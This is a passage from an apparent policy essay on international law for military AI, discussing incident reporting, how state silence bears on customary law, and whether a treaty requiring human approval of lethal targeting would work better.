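Incident reporting would tell other states what happened, which they often do not know. A useful report on a military incident would cover what the AI system did, whether a person approved each target, and how long that person had to decide. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which states adopted after Chernobyl, is a good model because it covers accidents at facilities run by companies as well as governments. However, governments left notification of accidents involving nuclear weapons voluntary, so they are likely to resist mandatory reporting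 of military AI incidents too.

In September, Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). If the channel stays confidential, it may prevent a crisis, but other states will learn nothing from it and have nothing to react to.

Public reporting would also make things harder for small states, because each report would give them constructive knowledge of another incident, and others could then ask why they had not objected. The reporting agreement should therefore bar anyone from treating silence about a report as acceptance. This would protect states whose foreign ministries have only a few lawyers. It would also protect the United States and China, but they would lose little by it, since their silence is more useful for blocking a ban than for proving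 a right.

Regular occasions to respond would put more pressure on AI-leading states. States could meet every year and answer a short list of questions, such as whether a weapon may attack a person whom no human has approved. A government could answer without accusing anyone or waiting for the facts of a particular strike. The expert group's sessions in 2027 and 2028 are an obvious place to start. The United States told the International Law Commission that most legal advice inside governments is confidential, so outsiders depend on published answers like these. A state that repeatedly declined to answer would still not have accepted the ban, but others could fairly say that it had announced no objection.

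A stricter version would treat silence as acceptance after a deadline, as treaty law does with reservations. This is unlikely to work because AI-leading states would probably refuse to join, or would file the same one-line reservation every year. The hundred states in the hypothetical can do more by themselves if they say in every protest that the absence of human approval made the killing unlawful, and repeat it after the next incident.

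### Would a treaty be better?

Supporters of a treaty can reply that custom is a slow way to get an uncertain rule. A treaty could define human approval, require governments to license and inspect AI companies, and set up a body to investigate incidents. Nobody would have to interpret a government's silence, because its signature would show whether it had agreed.

For red lines about companies, this reply is convincing. Customary law can require a government to take reasonable care, but it is very unlikely to produce a testing standard or an inspection schedule. For weapons, whether the reply is convincing depends on which states would join a treaty. Russia and the United States each have a veto in the Geneva talks, and Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did that in 1997, after talks under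 the same convention had disappointed them, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined the resulting treaty.

A treaty that the leading AI states did not join would not bind them, and it would not automatically show that custom bound them either. Israel told the International Law Commission that a state joining a treaty takes on obligations for itself, whereas a state expressing opinio juris says that others are bound too. The United States added that the need to repeat a rule in many treaties may suggest that it is not custom. Protests, silences and published legal views would therefore still matter in deciding whether custom binds the states outside the treaty, which would probably include some of those with the most capable systems.

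States can pursue both, but they need to be careful what they say while negotiating. A government that describes human control only as a goal for a future treaty gives the United States and Russia a reason to say that no such duty exists today. If it believes that the law of war already forbids leaving the decision to kill to a machine, it should present the treaty as a more detailed statement of that duty. It can say so at the expert group's first session in 2027 without anyone else's consent.
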